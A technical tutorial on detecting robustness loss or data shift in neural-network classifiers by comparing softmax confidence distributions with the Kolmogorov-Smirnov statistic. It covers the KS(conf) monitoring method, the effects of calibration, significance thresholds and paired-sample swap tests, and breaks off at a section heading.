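# Using Shifts in Softmax Confidence, Measured with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Statistic, to Check Classifier Robustness Without Labels

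## What the confidence comparison measures

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov comparison of softmax confidences is a way to look for lost robustness in a classifier without correct labels. A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a message, to one of a fixed set of classes, and most modern classifiers also give a confidence between 0 and 1 for the class they choose. The method collects these confidences on inputs in good condition and on inputs that have changed or may have changed, then measures the distance between the two distributions. A large distance is a warning that the classifier may no longer perform as it did.

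The direct way to check a classifier is to measure its accuracy, the share of inputs for which it predicts the true class. This requires the true class, or label, of every input checked, whereas the classifier's confidences are available as soon as it has run. Labels are scarce outside the laboratory, partly because they can be expensive. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) calculated that using crowd workers to label half a per cent of an estimated 500 million daily Twitter posts for hate speech would cost about $50,000 a day and occupy some 350 people for twelve hours each. Other labels arrive too late to be useful. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) studies a classifier that predicts whether a person will seek mental-health treatment, an outcome that can take months or years to appear. With delays that long,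 an alarm based on the classifier's measured precision never went off before the simulated period ended. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2022) point out in *STUDD* that some labels never arrive.

### From logits to confidence

For K classes, a neural-network classifier computes K raw scores, the logits z_1 to z_K. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

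Softmax converts logits of 4, 2 and 0 into outputs of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The classifier predicts the first class, and its top-class confidence is the largest output, 0.867. Much of the literature calls this the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. With K classes, it cannot fall below 1/K. Because the exponential grows fast, small changes in the logits can change the confidence considerably. For example, raising the first logit from 4 to 5 increases it to about 0.95.

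An input is clean if it is in the form the model is meant to receive, and perturbed if noise, blur, a deliberate attack or some other change has altered it. Robustness here means how much accuracy a classifier retains when its inputs are perturbed. A classifier that is right on 95% of clean images and 80% of blurred ones has an accuracy loss of 0.15. This comparison is fair only if the perturbation is label-preserving, meaning that the correct label for a blurred image of a cat is still "cat".

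A confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that it is right on a fraction p of the inputs to which it gives confidence p. Many classifiers are not calibrated. The usual problem is over-confidence, measured as the mean top-class confidence minus the accuracy on the same inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that its average confidence on its wrong answers was 86%. On pure Gaussian noise, its average confidence was 91%. The level of confidence alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier is right. The comparison relies on a weaker assumption, that a model's confidences under changed conditions tend to differ from its confidences under good ones.

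### Two uses: audit and monitoring

In an audit, the examiner perturbs the inputs and so has a clean and a perturbed copy of each. Kalita and Singh (2026) used this kind of set-up in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They applied each of six mild changes (rotation, brightness, Gaussian noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression) to every test image and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same and how far the top-class confidence moved. They did not use the KS statistic, but one could easily apply it to the same data by comparing the clean confidences with the perturbed confidences for each change, which would give six distances.

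An audit can also use an adversarial attack. In *Volatility in Certainty (VC)*, Hemmati, Ahmari and colleagues (2025) altered MNIST digits and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the model's error. They tracked a different label-free quantity, also computed from the softmax outputs, as the attack grew stronger. The attack formula uses the true label, so an examiner without labels would have to substitute the model's prediction on the unaltered image.

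The operator of a deployed model has no clean copies of the incoming data, and instead compares batches of recent confidences with a reference sample recorded under known good conditions. Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, describe an image-recognition system that records its reference sample at installation, while an expert is still on site to confirm the conditions. Somebody may later mount the camera upside down. Their example network, VGG19, correctly labelled a photograph of a ski, but labelled the same photograph a shovel when it was rotated 180 degrees. It labelled an entirely black image a web site and a field of random noise a tennis ball. A softmax classifier always returns one of the classes it was trained on, so the operator sees no error message in the predictions.

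### The distance D

To compare two samples of confidences, one first turns each into an empirical cumulative distribution. For any value t, F(t) is the share of the sample that is at or below t. Plotted against t, it is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1. The KS distance is the largest vertical gap between the clean staircase and the perturbed one:

D = max over t of |F_clean(t) − F_pert(t)|

D is 0 when the two empirical distribution functions coincide and 1 when every confidence in one sample lies below every confidence in the other. Computing D requires no assumption about the shape of either distribution, which is useful because confidences usually cluster near 1. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for detecting changes in data that arrive over time, describes the KS test as the most prominent classical test for one-dimensional samples.

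In this example, five clean inputs have confidences 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and five perturbed inputs have confidences 0.96, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55. The gap can change only at these ten values, so ten rows are enough.

| t | F_clean(t) | F_pert(t) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
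| 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.96 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.97 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

D is 0.6, reached at t = 0.75, where three of the five perturbed confidences are at or below t and none of the clean ones is. The direction of the shift is worth keeping, but the absolute value in the formula discards it. The downward distance is the largest value of F_pert(t) − F_clean(t), which grows when perturbed inputs receive lower confidences. The upward distance is the largest value of F_clean(t) − F_pert(t). D is the larger of the two. Here the downward distance is 0.6 and the upward distance is 0.

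With only five clean and five perturbed confidences, a gap of 0.6 out of a maximum of 1 is weak evidence that the distribution has changed. Suppose the ten confidences come from ten separate inputs, drawn independently. If clean and perturbed confidences had the same distribution, all 252 ways of splitting the ten ranked values into two groups of five would be equally likely, and 90 of those produce a gap of 0.6 or more. The exact two-sided p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large when the distributions are the same, is therefore 90/252, or about 0.36. Even D = 0.8 would give a p-value of about 0.08. With five values in each group, the p-value falls below the customary 0.05 only when the two groups are completely separated.

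With 50 inputs on each side, the same D of 0.6 would have a p-value of about one in a hundred million. With 10,000 on each side, a D of 0.02, too small to matter for most purposes, gives a p-value of roughly 0.04. D is the size of the shift in the sample, while the p-value depends on both that size and the number of inputs, so reporting only one of them leaves the result incomplete.

D also does not depend on which input received which confidence. If perturbation lowers one image from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises another from 0.6 to 0.9, the two pools are identical and D is 0. Kalita and Singh use the letter D for another quantity, the average absolute change in confidence per image, which here is 0.3. Neither measure reflects a change of class at constant confidence, such as from "cat, 0.9" to "dog, 0.9". Detecting such changes requires the flip rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes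 under perturbation.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The test directly checks whether the confidences changed, but people who run it usually want to know whether accuracy fell. An intermediate claim is that the inputs changed. Each of these three claims needs different evidence.

If a classifier's confidences change, it is fairly safe to infer that its inputs have changed. Sun and Lampert explain that a trained network is a deterministic function, so inputs with the same distribution produce outputs with the same distribution. A real difference in the confidences must therefore come from the inputs, provided that the model has not been changed by, for example, a software update or a switch to a compressed copy of the network. It is less safe to infer from unchanged confidences that the inputs are unchanged, because very different inputs can produce the same distribution of confidences.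 Sun and Lampert grant that a test on outputs could in principle miss a relevant change in the inputs, but report that this did not seem to happen in their experiments.

A change in the inputs does not always lower a classifier's accuracy. Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate this with two classifiers trained on different features of the same data, where a shift ruins only the classifier that depends on the feature that moved. In the extended version of *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert define the condition they want to detect as any difference between the input distributions at training time and prediction time, which includes harmless changes. One of their examples is a supermarket where customers suddenly buy only the cheap products. The classifier was trained on all of these products, and its accuracy might even rise.

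Accuracy can also fall when the distribution of inputs stays the same. The joint distribution of an input X and its true class Y factors as P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X), and the top-class confidence depends only on X. If a bank changes its definition of fraud, P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not. The classifier assigns the same confidences to the same transactions, but more of its answers are wrong. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal this. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* reports a similar case. Two-sample KS tests on the three most influential input features gave p-values well above 0.05 throughout, while precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Those tests examined input features one at a time, not confidences, so the result shows that such tests can miss a real decline, but not whether a confidence test would have detected it.

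In an audit, the examiner altered the inputs and so already knows that they changed. A label-preserving perturbation also rules out the problem with P(Y|X). The examiner still doesn't know whether a shift in confidence accompanies a loss of accuracy. An examiner with labels can measure that loss directly, so the confidence comparison is most useful on unlabelled inputs, such as images collected where the model will run. In monitoring, all three of these points are uncertain.

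### Origins

Testing a classifier's outputs for change came out of research on concept drift, the study of data whose distribution changes over time. Sethi and Kantardzic credit Dries and Rückert with suggesting in 2009 that one could monitor a stream of class-probability estimates with a KS test, a Wilcoxon rank-sum test or a two-sample t-test. Zliobaite (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, proposed applying hypothesis tests to classifier outputs when labels arrive late. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, her method compares a reference window of outputs with a more recent window and raises an alarm when the two differ significantly. Her experiments used the same three tests and showed that the method could detect drift.

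According to Sun and Lampert, her setting was binary classification, where one probability determines the other because the two sum to one. A network with a thousand classes returns a thousand numbers, and two-sample tests lose much of their power in so many dimensions.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found evidence that the largest softmax output is informative by itself when they used it to spot errors one input at a time. A randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher top-class confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 97% of the time on MNIST, and 87% of the time on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in a hundred classes. Sun and Lampert described KS(conf) in 2018 and presented a conference version in 2019. It applies the KS test to the top-class confidence alone, so it works for any number of classes. It tests batches because a cut-off on single inputs can catch more bad ones only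 by raising more false alarms. Sun and Lampert argue that with a batch test, the operator can detect more at the same rate of false alarms by enlarging the batch.

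## How to compute the confidence shift, step by step

Audits and monitoring both rely on the distance D, but they need different preparation.

### Preparing an audit

The examiner first chooses the classifier and the preprocessing, which is everything done to an input before it reaches the network, such as resizing an image. Both should stay the same for the clean and perturbed runs, or D will include the effect of the change. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, should be inactive because it can make confidences differ between two runs on identical inputs.

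Perturbations belong at the start of this chain. Sun and Lampert distort the original photographs before any resizing, and Kalita and Singh perturb images at their native resolution. Noise from a real camera sensor also enters before resizing. The order matters because shrinking an image usually averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some of the noise added beforehand.

The inputs should not have been used in training, because networks tend to be unusually confident about their training examples. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe a network whose probabilities overfitted the CIFAR-100 training images while its error on test images fell from 29% to 27%. An audit on training images would partly measure how much of this extra confidence the perturbation removes.

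The clean and perturbed sets should come from the same inputs. Kalita and Singh use OCTMNIST, among other datasets, which contains small retinal scans in four classes. Healthy retinas make up 47% of its validation images but only a quarter of its test images. Comparing clean validation images with perturbed test images could therefore show a shift even if the perturbation had no effect. Using the same inputs makes the two lists of confidence values statistically dependent, which affects the p-value but not the calculation of D.

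The next step is to choose the perturbations, which should resemble changes that may occur in use and must preserve the label. Kalita and Singh chose mild settings: a rotation of 2 degrees, brightness and contrast raised by 10%, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a slight blur, and JPEG compression at quality 75. To check the labels, they had a vision-language model classify 360 perturbed images and 60 clean ones without the original labels, and it assigned the original class to all 420. This is good evidence that the perturbations as a group preserve the label, but the check covered only 20 images for each perturbation on each dataset. With no failures in 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The check also left out the retinal scans, and stronger settings would need a separate check.

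The examiner should also confirm that each perturbation changes the inputs. Kalita and Singh found that their 2-degree rotation left every OCTMNIST image unchanged. These images are 28 pixels wide, so the rotation moves even the corner pixels by less than half a pixel along either axis, and nearest-pixel rounding returns them to their original positions. An audit using this rotation would have produced D = 0, which looks like perfect robustness. D can also be small because the confidences really are stable. When Sun and Lampert flipped photographs horizontally, the confidences of all five networks they tested hardly moved, presumably because the networks had learned this symmetry or had trained on flipped copies.

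How far a perturbation moves the pixels is a poor guide to its effect, so pixel distance is not a good common scale for different perturbations. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved the images about half as far as the brightness change did (9.3 against 19.1), but it changed 21.7% of the predictions of Kalita and Singh's networks, against 2.8% for brightness. It is safer to compare several severities of one perturbation, or several models at the same severity.

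The examiner then runs the classifier on every clean and perturbed input. Computing D requires only the top-class confidence, but the examiner should save all the softmax outputs in order to calculate the flip rate and later repeat the analysis at a different calibration. The outputs should keep their full numerical precision. As *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out, low-precision scores leave groups of inputs with identical confidences, and such ties complicate the test.

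Saving the predicted classes also makes it possible to run the KS test separately for each class. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) does this in addition to testing the confidences of all inputs together. If confidence falls for inputs predicted as cats and rises for those predicted as dogs, the two shifts can cancel out in the combined sample but still show up in the per-class tests. The per-class samples are smaller, though, and running many tests requires stricter thresholds.

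### Calculating D and its direction

The KS statistic can compare two samples with each other or one sample with a known reference distribution (*Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, 2025). An audit compares two samples.

To find D, the examiner merges the two lists, sorts the values from lowest to highest, and goes through them in order, keeping separate counts of the clean and perturbed confidences. After each distinct value t, the examiner divides each count by the size of its list to get F_clean(t) and F_pert(t). The examiner records the largest gap between them in each direction; these are the downward and upward distances. D is the larger of the two, and the examiner also records the confidence t at which it occurs.

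Suppose an audit of 1,000 inputs gives these cumulative counts:

| Confidence t | Clean inputs at or below t | Perturbed inputs at or below t | F_pert(t) − F_clean(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 60 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 160 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 250 | 370 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 640 | 0.14 |

The largest gap in the table is 0.14, at a confidence of 0.99. For comparison, two clean samples of 1,000 would typically differ by about 0.04 through chance alone. D is at least 0.14, but it could be larger because the curves may be further apart between the listed values. Above 0.99, for instance, the perturbed curve could reach 1 while the clean curve is still at 0.50, a gap of 0.50. The clean curve could instead reach 1 while the perturbed curve is still at 0.64, an upward distance of 0.36, which is larger than any downward gap in the table. The calculation has to use every recorded value because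 half of the clean confidences lie above 0.99, and four cut-offs are too few to settle even the direction of the largest shift.

If the full lists confirm that the largest gap is at 0.99, the gap of 0.14 means that the classifier gave confidences above 0.99 to 500 of the clean inputs but to only 360 of the perturbed ones. If a company lets the classifier act without review only when its confidence is above 0.99, its staff would have to review 140 more cases in every thousand. A gap of 0.14 at a confidence of 0.50 would instead mean that the perturbation had left many more predictions close to guesses.

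### Plotting D against severity

A single severity can give a misleading result, so the examiner should repeat the calculation at several severities and plot the downward and upward distances against severity. Sun and Lampert found that D often rises steadily with the damage, but not always. For ResNet50, very strong blur was harder to detect from single confidences than moderately strong blur. They saw a larger reversal when they replaced a growing share of each image's pixels with pure black or white.

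They did not report D for these experiments, but two of their figures limit its possible values. The first is the probability that a random undistorted image receives a higher confidence than a random distorted one. This probability equals 0.5 plus the average of F_pert − F_clean over the clean confidences. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so the downward distance is at least the probability minus 0.5. The second figure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of values, and D cannot exceed it.

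For the network NASNetAlarge with 60% of the pixels replaced, the probability was 0.88 and the total variation distance was 0.63, so D was between 0.38 and 0.63. With 80% replaced, the total variation distance fell to 0.16, so D was at most about 0.16. Someone who tested only the 80% setting could have concluded that the network tolerated this damage well. With every pixel replaced, the network's average confidence was higher than on undamaged photographs, which is a reason to plot the two directions separately. But an image made only of random black and white pixels no longer has a true class, so a robustness audit should stop well before that point.

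### Monitoring with KS(conf)

KS(conf) compares each batch with the reference sample in two stages. Sun and Lampert call the first stage calibration, although it does not adjust the classifier's probabilities. The operator runs the classifier on n reference inputs, sorts their confidences into Z_1 to Z_n, and adds the end points Z_0 = 0 and Z_{n+1} = 1. The cumulative curve F joins these points with straight lines. For any confidence p between Z_k and Z_{k+1},

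F(p) = k/(n+1) + (p − Z_k) / ((n+1)(Z_{k+1} − Z_k))

The formula requires distinct reference confidences, which the operator can ensure by adding a tiny amount of random noise.

In the second stage, the operator takes a batch of m new inputs and replaces each confidence Z with Z' = F(Z), its relative position among the reference confidences. A value of 0.3 means that about 30% of the reference confidences are lower. If conditions have not changed, the transformed values are spread approximately evenly between 0 and 1. The operator sorts them into Z'_1 to Z'_m and measures their distance from the uniform distribution:

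KS = max( max over k of {Z'_k − (k−1)/m}, max over k of {k/m − Z'_k} )

The first inner maximum is the upward distance and the second is the downward distance. These distances only need to be checked at the batch's own values, because the batch's curve jumps at those values and is flat between them, while the uniform curve rises steadily.

For example, if the reference confidences are 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, F takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at these points. F then converts batch confidences of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.96 to 0.175, 0.300 and 0.667. The upward distance is 0.175, and the downward distance is 2/3 − 0.300, or about 0.37. The KS value is the larger of the two, and it occurs at the second input, whose original confidence was 0.85. Three inputs are far too few to support any conclusion.

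These formulas come from the extended version of *KS(conf)*. The 2018 preprint contains errors that matter when implementing the method. It calls F the inverse of the cumulative curve, and it divides by n instead of n + 1, which would let F rise above 1. Its KS formula also has stray minus signs.

The transformation lets every later batch be compared with the same simple distribution, the uniform. It also avoids binning the confidences, which would be awkward when most of them are close to 1. However, the formula assumes that F is exact, so the reference sample should be much larger than a batch. Sun and Lampert used 50,000 reference images and batches of up to 10,000. They suggest the two-sample form as an alternative for large batches. They also suggest developing a one-sided version, since confidences fall more often than they rise and such a test might need smaller batches.

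The check takes little computation. The operator sorts the n reference confidences only once, which takes on the order of n log n operations. Each batch of m inputs then takes at most on the order of m log n operations, mainly to find where each new confidence falls among the reference values. With 50,000 reference values, a binary search needs about 16 comparisons per input. Running the classifier takes far longer. Even the fastest network in the experiments took 3.3 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics processor and 682 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi Zero, a very small computer. If a device cannot store the whole reference sample, it can keep an approximate curve in a compact data structure such as a t-digest.

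The preprint adds an optional step that shows the operator w example images from a batch of m to help find the cause of an alarm. Sun and Lampert divide the range from 0 to 1 into about m/w equal bins, count the transformed confidences in each, and draw w images at random from the fullest bin. Under reference conditions, each bin should hold about w images. With m = 1,000 and w = 10, for example, there are 100 bins that should hold about ten images each. If one bin holds 40, about 30 of those images probably come from the unexpected data.

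An operator can also update the comparison after every input instead of waiting for a full batch. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a detector that computes the KS distance between a sliding window of the most recent scores and a frozen reference curve. KSWIN, an earlier method, compares the newest scores in a window with a sample of older ones from the same window. It needs no initial reference period, but if the inputs deteriorate slowly, the older scores deteriorate too, unlike a frozen reference, and the difference may remain small.

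### What leaves D unchanged

D depends only on the order of the confidences, so applying a strictly increasing function g, such as the logarithm or the square, to both samples doesn't change D or either directional distance. A confidence c is at or below t exactly when g(c) is at or below g(t), so each new curve has the same height at g(t) as the original had at t. The largest gap moves from t to g(t), but its size stays the same.

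As a result, D doesn't measure how far the confidences moved. If all clean confidences are between 0.98 and 0.99, D is 1 whether the perturbed ones are all between 0.96 and 0.97 or all below 0.5. The difference in mean confidence is small in the first case and large in the second.

Sun and Lampert infer from this property that over-confident outputs do not harm KS(conf) and that the method is "compatible with and invariant to" techniques that calibrate a classifier's scores. The inference holds if calibration applies a strictly increasing function to the top-class confidences, which common calibration methods often don't do.

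Temperature scaling is the most popular of these methods. It divides all the logits by a positive constant T, the temperature, which the user normally fits on labelled data. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidences and a temperature below 1 raises them. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predicted class does too. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear scaler that never changes a predicted class. This guarantee concerns the order of the classes for one input, whereas D depends on the order of the confidences across inputs.

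The top-class confidence at temperature T depends on the gaps d_j between the largest logit and each of the others:

confidence = 1 / (1 + sum over j of exp(−d_j/T))

With two classes there is only one gap, and a larger gap gives a higher confidence at every temperature. The order of the inputs cannot change, so D stays the same. With more classes, the order can change. Take two inputs to a four-class model, one with gaps of 1, 10 and 10 and the other with gaps of 2, 2 and 2:

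| Temperature | Confidence, gaps (1, 10, 10) | Confidence, gaps (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The first input has one close rival class and the second has three that are somewhat further away. At a low temperature, the closest rival dominates the sum, so the second input gets the higher confidence. At a higher temperature, the more distant rivals contribute more to the sum, and the first input gets the higher confidence. If all clean inputs were like the first and all perturbed inputs like the second, the downward distance would be 1 at temperature 1. D would fall to 0 at a temperature of about 0.91, and at 0.5 the upward distance would be 1, so changing only the temperature would reverse the result.

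Real samples are more mixed, and the sources disagree about how often such swaps occur. Kalita and Singh state that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of the top-class confidences unchanged. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* gives a three-class counterexample but argues that swaps are very rare, because the confidences of two inputs are equal only at isolated temperatures. This shows that exact ties are rare, but two inputs swap whenever their only crossing point lies between the old and new temperatures. In the example above, every temperature below about 0.91 reverses the order. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a three-image case in which a temperature of 0.3 swaps one pair and a temperature of 3 swaps another.

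Experiments also suggest that swaps are common enough to matter. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured how often each of 523 image classifiers gave a correct prediction a higher confidence than a wrong one. This measure depends only on the ranking, so temperature scaling must have changed the ranking when it improved the measure, as it usually did. Even in Kalita and Singh's results, the same measure rises from 0.950 to 0.951 on one dataset. None of these experiments measured the effect on D, which may often be small.

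Other calibration methods give even less assurance. Guo and colleagues describe Platt scaling for two classes, which multiplies the logit of one class by a constant a and adds a constant b. If b is not zero, it shifts confidence towards one class, so a confident prediction of that class can end up with higher confidence than a prediction of the other class that was slightly more confident before scaling. Matrix scaling, which mixes the logits of different classes, can change the predicted class.

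Histogram binning replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value. If it is applied directly to the top-class confidence and the values increase from bin to bin, it can lower D but never raise it, because D then depends only on the gaps between the two cumulative distributions at the bin edges. In the audit of 1,000 inputs, bins with edges at 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99 would give a D of 0.14, however large the original D was. With many classes, Guo and colleagues bin each class's scores separately and then rescale them, which can also change the predicted class.

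Sun and Lampert are therefore right that KS(conf) is compatible with calibration, since the operator can treat any fixed calibration step as part of the classifier. But their claim of invariance is too broad, because the reference sample and every later batch need the same calibration. An operator who recalibrates the model has to rebuild the reference curve. For temperature scaling, an operator who has saved all the softmax outputs can do this without running the classifier again. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each output to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one has the same effect as dividing the original logits by T.

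## What the two-sample test assumes, and what to do when it does not hold

Two samples of confidences almost never give a D of exactly zero, even when nothing has changed, so an examiner needs a threshold that D seldom exceeds by chance. The null hypothesis of the two-sample KS test is that both samples come from the same distribution. The standard threshold also assumes that the confidences are independent, within and between samples, and that their distribution is continuous, so that no two values are equal. Audits and monitoring often violate these assumptions, which can cause false alarms or hide real shifts, depending on the violation.

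### Thresholds and sample sizes

If the assumptions hold, chance affects D in the same way for every classifier, because D depends only on the order of the values. For samples of n and m confidences, D multiplied by sqrt(nm/(n+m)) approaches a fixed distribution, the Kolmogorov distribution, as *A Shortcut to Statistically Steady-State Turbulence with Flow Matching* (2026) sets out. Unless D is very small, the p-value is approximately

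p ≈ 2 · exp(−2 · D² · nm/(n+m))

Setting p to 0.05 and solving for D gives the 5% threshold:

D = 1.358 · sqrt((n+m)/(nm))

For a 1% threshold, the factor is 1.628 instead of 1.358.

| Inputs on each side | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.230 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The p-value depends on sample size as well as D, so in a large audit even trivial shifts will be statistically significant. A D of 0.05 has a p-value of 0.16 with 1,000 inputs in each sample, reaches the 5% threshold at about 1,475, and has a p-value of about 3 in 100 billion with 10,000. With 50,000 inputs in each sample, the 5% threshold for D is below 0.009, so a perturbation that pushes one input in a hundred below some confidence level is enough to produce a significant result. The turbulence paper, which uses about 10,000 pooled values,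 reports D and omits the p-value because the p-value becomes too small for a computer to represent. With 10,000 values in each sample, this happens once D exceeds roughly 0.27.

In very small samples, the approximation is poor. If five clean and five perturbed confidences are completely separated, the exact p-value is 2/252, or 0.008, but the approximation gives 0.013. *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values for the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2021) quotes the statistician Hodges, who in the 1950s found the approximation "highly inaccurate" for samples of 12 to 18 values. Computers can now calculate exact p-values for much larger samples, so there is little reason to use the approximation for small ones.

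An examiner who decides in advance to test only the downward distance can use a slightly lower threshold. *Computing the Cumulative Distribution Function and Quantiles of the One-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov Statistic* (2018) gives exp(−2x²) as the large-sample probability that a scaled one-sided distance exceeds x. This lowers the 5% factor to 1.224 and the threshold for 1,000 inputs per side from 0.061 to 0.055. The test then can't detect a rise in confidence. Choosing the direction after seeing the data would roughly double the false-alarm rate.

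### When both samples come from the same inputs

The clean and perturbed confidences in an audit are not independent, because an image that is easy to classify usually remains easy after a slight blur.

To see the effect, fix one confidence level t. For input i, let A_i be 1 if the clean confidence is at or below t and 0 otherwise, and let B_i be the same indicator for the perturbed confidence. The gap between the two curves at t is the average of B_i − A_i. Under the null hypothesis both curves have the same height p at t, so each indicator has variance p(1−p). If the correlation between the two indicators is ρ, then

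Var(gap) = [p(1−p) + p(1−p) − 2ρ·p(1−p)] / n = 2p(1−p)(1−ρ) / n

With both curves at 0.5, n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.8, the gap has a variance of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.010, compared with 0.022 for two independent samples. The standard deviation is smaller because an input contributes to the gap only if its two confidences fall on opposite sides of t. Only about 100 of the 1,000 inputs meet this condition here, and the gap depends on how many of them cross downwards and how many upwards.

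D is affected in the same way. Suppose a perturbation leaves 800 of 1,000 confidences unchanged and replaces the other 200 with independent draws from the same distribution, so that ρ = 0.8 at every t. Only the 200 can produce a gap, so D is one fifth of what two independent samples of 200 would give, and its 5% threshold is 0.136/5, or 0.027. The standard threshold of 0.061 is more than twice as high. For an observed D of 0.04, the standard test would give a p-value of 0.40, but the correct value is about 0.0007.

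The standard test is therefore too cautious whenever clean and perturbed confidences are positively correlated, as they nearly always are under mild perturbations. The pairing is no reason to doubt a significant result, but a non-significant result is poor evidence of robustness.

Bugni, Bunting and Ren (2024), in *Marginal homogeneity tests with panel data*, measured this loss in simulations that compared repeated measurements of the same units. They used the Cramér-von Mises statistic, which adds up squared gaps between the curves instead of taking the largest gap. When two measurements had a correlation of 0.5, a 5% test that ignored the pairing rejected a true null hypothesis only about 1% of the time. With 480 units and a real difference, the test that ignored the pairing detected the difference in 29% of simulations, compared with 65% for a test that respected it. When the correlation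 was close to zero, ignoring the pairing barely changed the false-alarm rate. Bugni and colleagues say their analysis extends in principle to the KS statistic evaluated at a fixed, finite set of points.

#### Disjoint halves

The simplest remedy is to split the inputs at random into two halves and use the clean confidences of one half and the perturbed confidences of the other. The samples are then independent, so the standard threshold applies. However, this discards half of the confidences and the benefit of pairing. With 1,000 inputs, each half has 500, and the 5% threshold rises to 0.086. In the example with ρ = 0.8, an examiner would need 10,000 inputs to reduce the standard deviation of the gap to the 0.010 that 1,000 pairs give.

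#### The swap test

A better remedy keeps the pairs and builds the threshold from the data:

1. Calculate D from the original clean and perturbed confidences.
2. For each input, toss a coin, and exchange its clean and perturbed confidences if the coin lands heads.
3. Calculate D again from the two rearranged lists.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the rearrangements whose D is at least as large as the original, add one, and divide by the number of rearrangements plus one. The result is the p-value.

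The test is exact for any number of inputs if the two confidences in each pair are exchangeable, meaning that a clean confidence of 0.9 with a perturbed one of 0.7 is as likely as the reverse, and the same holds for all other values. Swapping the confidences within a pair then gives data that were as likely as the data observed.

Exchangeable pairs have equal distributions of clean and perturbed confidence, but the converse is false. Suppose a perturbation moves one third of inputs from 0.5 to 0.7, one third from 0.7 to 0.9, and one third from 0.9 to 0.5. The two distributions are identical, so the null hypothesis is true, but the pairs are not exchangeable because (0.5, 0.7) occurs and (0.7, 0.5) never does. The swap test is only approximate in this case, but Bugni and colleagues prove that with two measurements per unit, its false-alarm rate still approaches the chosen level as the number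 of units grows. A swap only reverses the sign of an input's contribution to the gap, which leaves the variance of the gap unchanged when the two distributions are equal. In their simulations of this case, the paired test rejected between 4.2% and 5.3% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, even with samples as small as 30.

In *Testing marginal homogeneity in Hilbert spaces with applications to stock market returns*, Ditzhaus and Gaigall (2020) ruled out such permutation tests for paired data because the pairs need not be exchangeable. But according to Bugni and colleagues, Ditzhaus and Gaigall showed in a 2022 paper that permutation is valid in large samples.

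The 2020 paper offers a bootstrap that doesn't rely on exchangeability but is justified only for large samples. Adapted to D, it draws n whole pairs at random with replacement. At each t, it calculates the gap between the new curves and subtracts the gap in the original data, which removes any real shift and leaves the random variation. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of the largest remaining gap serves as the 5% threshold. Ditzhaus and Gaigall used a Cramér-von Mises statistic, and with 20 pairs and strong dependence their test rejected about 3.5% of true null hypotheses instead of 5%.

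Audits often use several severities. Testing them all at once by shuffling each input's clean, mildly blurred and heavily blurred confidences among the three lists can reject true null hypotheses too often. Bugni and colleagues found that with three measurements per unit, such a test rejected about 13% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level when some pairs of measurements were more closely related than others. Audits are likely to have this structure, since neighbouring severities give more similar confidences than distant ones. Bugni and colleagues correct the problem by studentizing the statistic, which means scaling the gaps by their estimated variances and covariances. An examiner can also compare each severity with the clean confidences separately and then correct for the number of tests.

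### Related inputs within one sample

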